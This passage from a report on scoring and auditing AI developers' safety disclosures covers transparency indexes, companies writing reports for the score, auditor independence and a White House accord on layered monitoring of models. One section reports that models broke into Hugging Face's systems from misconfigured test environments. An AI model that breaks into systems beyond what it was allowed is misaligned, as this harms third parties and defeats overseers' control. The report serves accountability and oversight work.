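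| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | No | No | F |

Participation in the transparency index fell sharply, from 14 of 19 companies contacted in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025. All seven had taken part before. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report, a fairly direct statement of fatigue. Others gave different reasons, such as not considering themselves AI developers. Companies could reuse few of their old answers because so many indicators were new, which may have discouraged some from taking part, but the stricter criteria may also have put off those that expected a poor score.

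Participation in the institute's survey has been steadier. Five of eight companies answered the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). Five also answered in 2026, though xAI dropped out and at least one other company joined. Those five have the five best grades, but Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by only a hundredth of a point. Answering may raise a company's grade, because it supplies evidence and because taking part is itself one of the indicators. Companies with something good to report may also be more willing to answer.

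NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* quotes Mistral as saying it finished last because the index doesn't suit how it develops models. Users can download and modify many of Mistral's models, so some indicators may fit badly. Others, such as having a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, apply to any developer. Mistral could also have explained the problem in the survey, which the institute says it asked the company "many, many times" to answer.

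Scorers may be able to reduce the reporting burden themselves. For the six companies that filed no report, Wan and colleagues searched public documents by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found additional information for 13 indicators per company but missed information that people had found for eight. Experts still had to discard results that only looked relevant. But if scorers can find most published facts this way, they can limit their questionnaires to unpublished information.

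### Writing for the score

Participants in the G7 process objected that ranking companies would encourage them to write their reports to score points, and the transparency index provides some evidence of this. Wan and colleagues sent each company a draft of its scores. The companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and their totals rose by almost ten points on average. The companies are unlikely to have changed their practices much in those few weeks.

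For an index of transparency, though, extra disclosure is the purpose. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which they might never have done without the index. Publishing more to raise a score would be more worrying in an evaluation of frameworks, where a company can gain points by adding a promise. Stelling and colleagues suggest an improvement for each criterion, which helps companies that want to improve but also those that only want to look good.

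The usual reply is that unscored reports go unread. This is plausible but hard to prove, because few people have tried to measure readership. Scorers do read the reports closely, and several of the findings above exist only because they did.

Scoring doesn't seem to motivate every company to excel. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues think that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, scoring works better for holding companies to a minimum standard than for getting them to compete for the top rank.

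How a scorer awards points matters more than whether it publishes a ranking. One of the institute's indicators tracks whether a company filed a G7 report, but filing alone is weak evidence of care. Points for dated, checkable facts would be better. Wan and colleagues also give credit to a company that admits it lacks information and names whoever has it, which removes one reason to pad a report. Replacing some criteria each year makes it harder for companies to write for the score, but replacing most of them, as happened with the transparency index in 2025, makes it hard to compare years. Keeping a core set of criteria fixed and changing the rest would avoid both problems.

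### Before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

No score can reflect a fact the developer hasn't noticed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three similar incidents, the earliest from April.

The Future of Life Institute's panel, which graded evidence gathered up to 3 June, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and praised its tests for misaligned behaviour. At least one of the incidents had happened by that date, but Anthropic didn't know about it, so nobody could have learned of it from the company's routine reports. Anthropic did not raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment until its August report.

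Readers could have learned about the general danger from the high cyber-risk rating OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The institute also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model was widely used inside the company. Yet the same index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with various outside testers. Both judgements may have been fair, since a company can be good at measuring what its models can do and still run the tests in a place that isn't secure.

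After Anthropic's incidents, it emerged that the test environment had been misconfigured and that the failure had gone unnoticed for months. Both facts would have been more useful in advance. A routine report could cover them in two lines by giving the date when someone last checked that test environments were closed off and the number of days staff took to notice a staged breach. Such questions look obvious in hindsight, but the next incident may well involve something else. An open question about what nearly went wrong in the past three months would bring more problems to light, provided the company looks for near misses.

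### What an auditor can check

Scorers have to take a company's word for most things, whereas an auditor can check its report against records that the public can't see. This kind of check, by someone other than the report's author, is called assurance. How much it achieves depends on the claim, as these illustrative examples show.

| Claim in the report | What the auditor can examine | What remains uncertain |
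|---|---|---|
| We tested the model without its safeguards | Test logs and the model's version number | Whether the test resembles a real attack |
| The safety team can delay a release | Written powers, and cases where the team used them | Whether it would do so under commercial pressure |
| Our monitoring catches 90% of known bad behaviour | Past results, and a new sample chosen by the auditor | How much bad behaviour nobody knows about |
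| The remaining risk is low | The argument and the evidence cited for it | Much of the conclusion, which rests on judgement |

An auditor is therefore most useful for claims that already have numbers and dates. Boilerplate is difficult to audit because no record could disprove the claim that a company "regularly" reviews its controls. The auditor also needs the earlier versions of the framework because, as Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current text will accept every unannounced change as the new standard.

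An evaluator's independence matters as much as its access. In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute asks companies about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators, and whether any evaluator depends on them for business. A company that chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it next year has some influence over how bluntly the auditor writes.

Many developers' frameworks describe little internal checking for an outside auditor to build on. Seven of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit.

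Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly outside audits starting in 2028, too late for the reports that developers publish in 2026 and 2027. Audits add to the work of staff who know the evaluations, but they could also save those staff work if regulators elsewhere accepted the auditor's findings instead of asking the developer to prove the same facts again.

A voluntary arrangement may produce audits sooner. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control:

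- monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives reports from both the team and the auditor

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or set a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Until they do, two companies could pass audits that involved very different checks. The auditor reports to the board, so the public will learn little unless the company publishes the findings.

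On 4 October Trump followed up by announcing a federal task force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Its officials have met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline should make it easier to see which companies have appointed an auditor. To judge the audits, readers will also need to know which claims each auditor examined, what records it saw and what it couldn't confirm.
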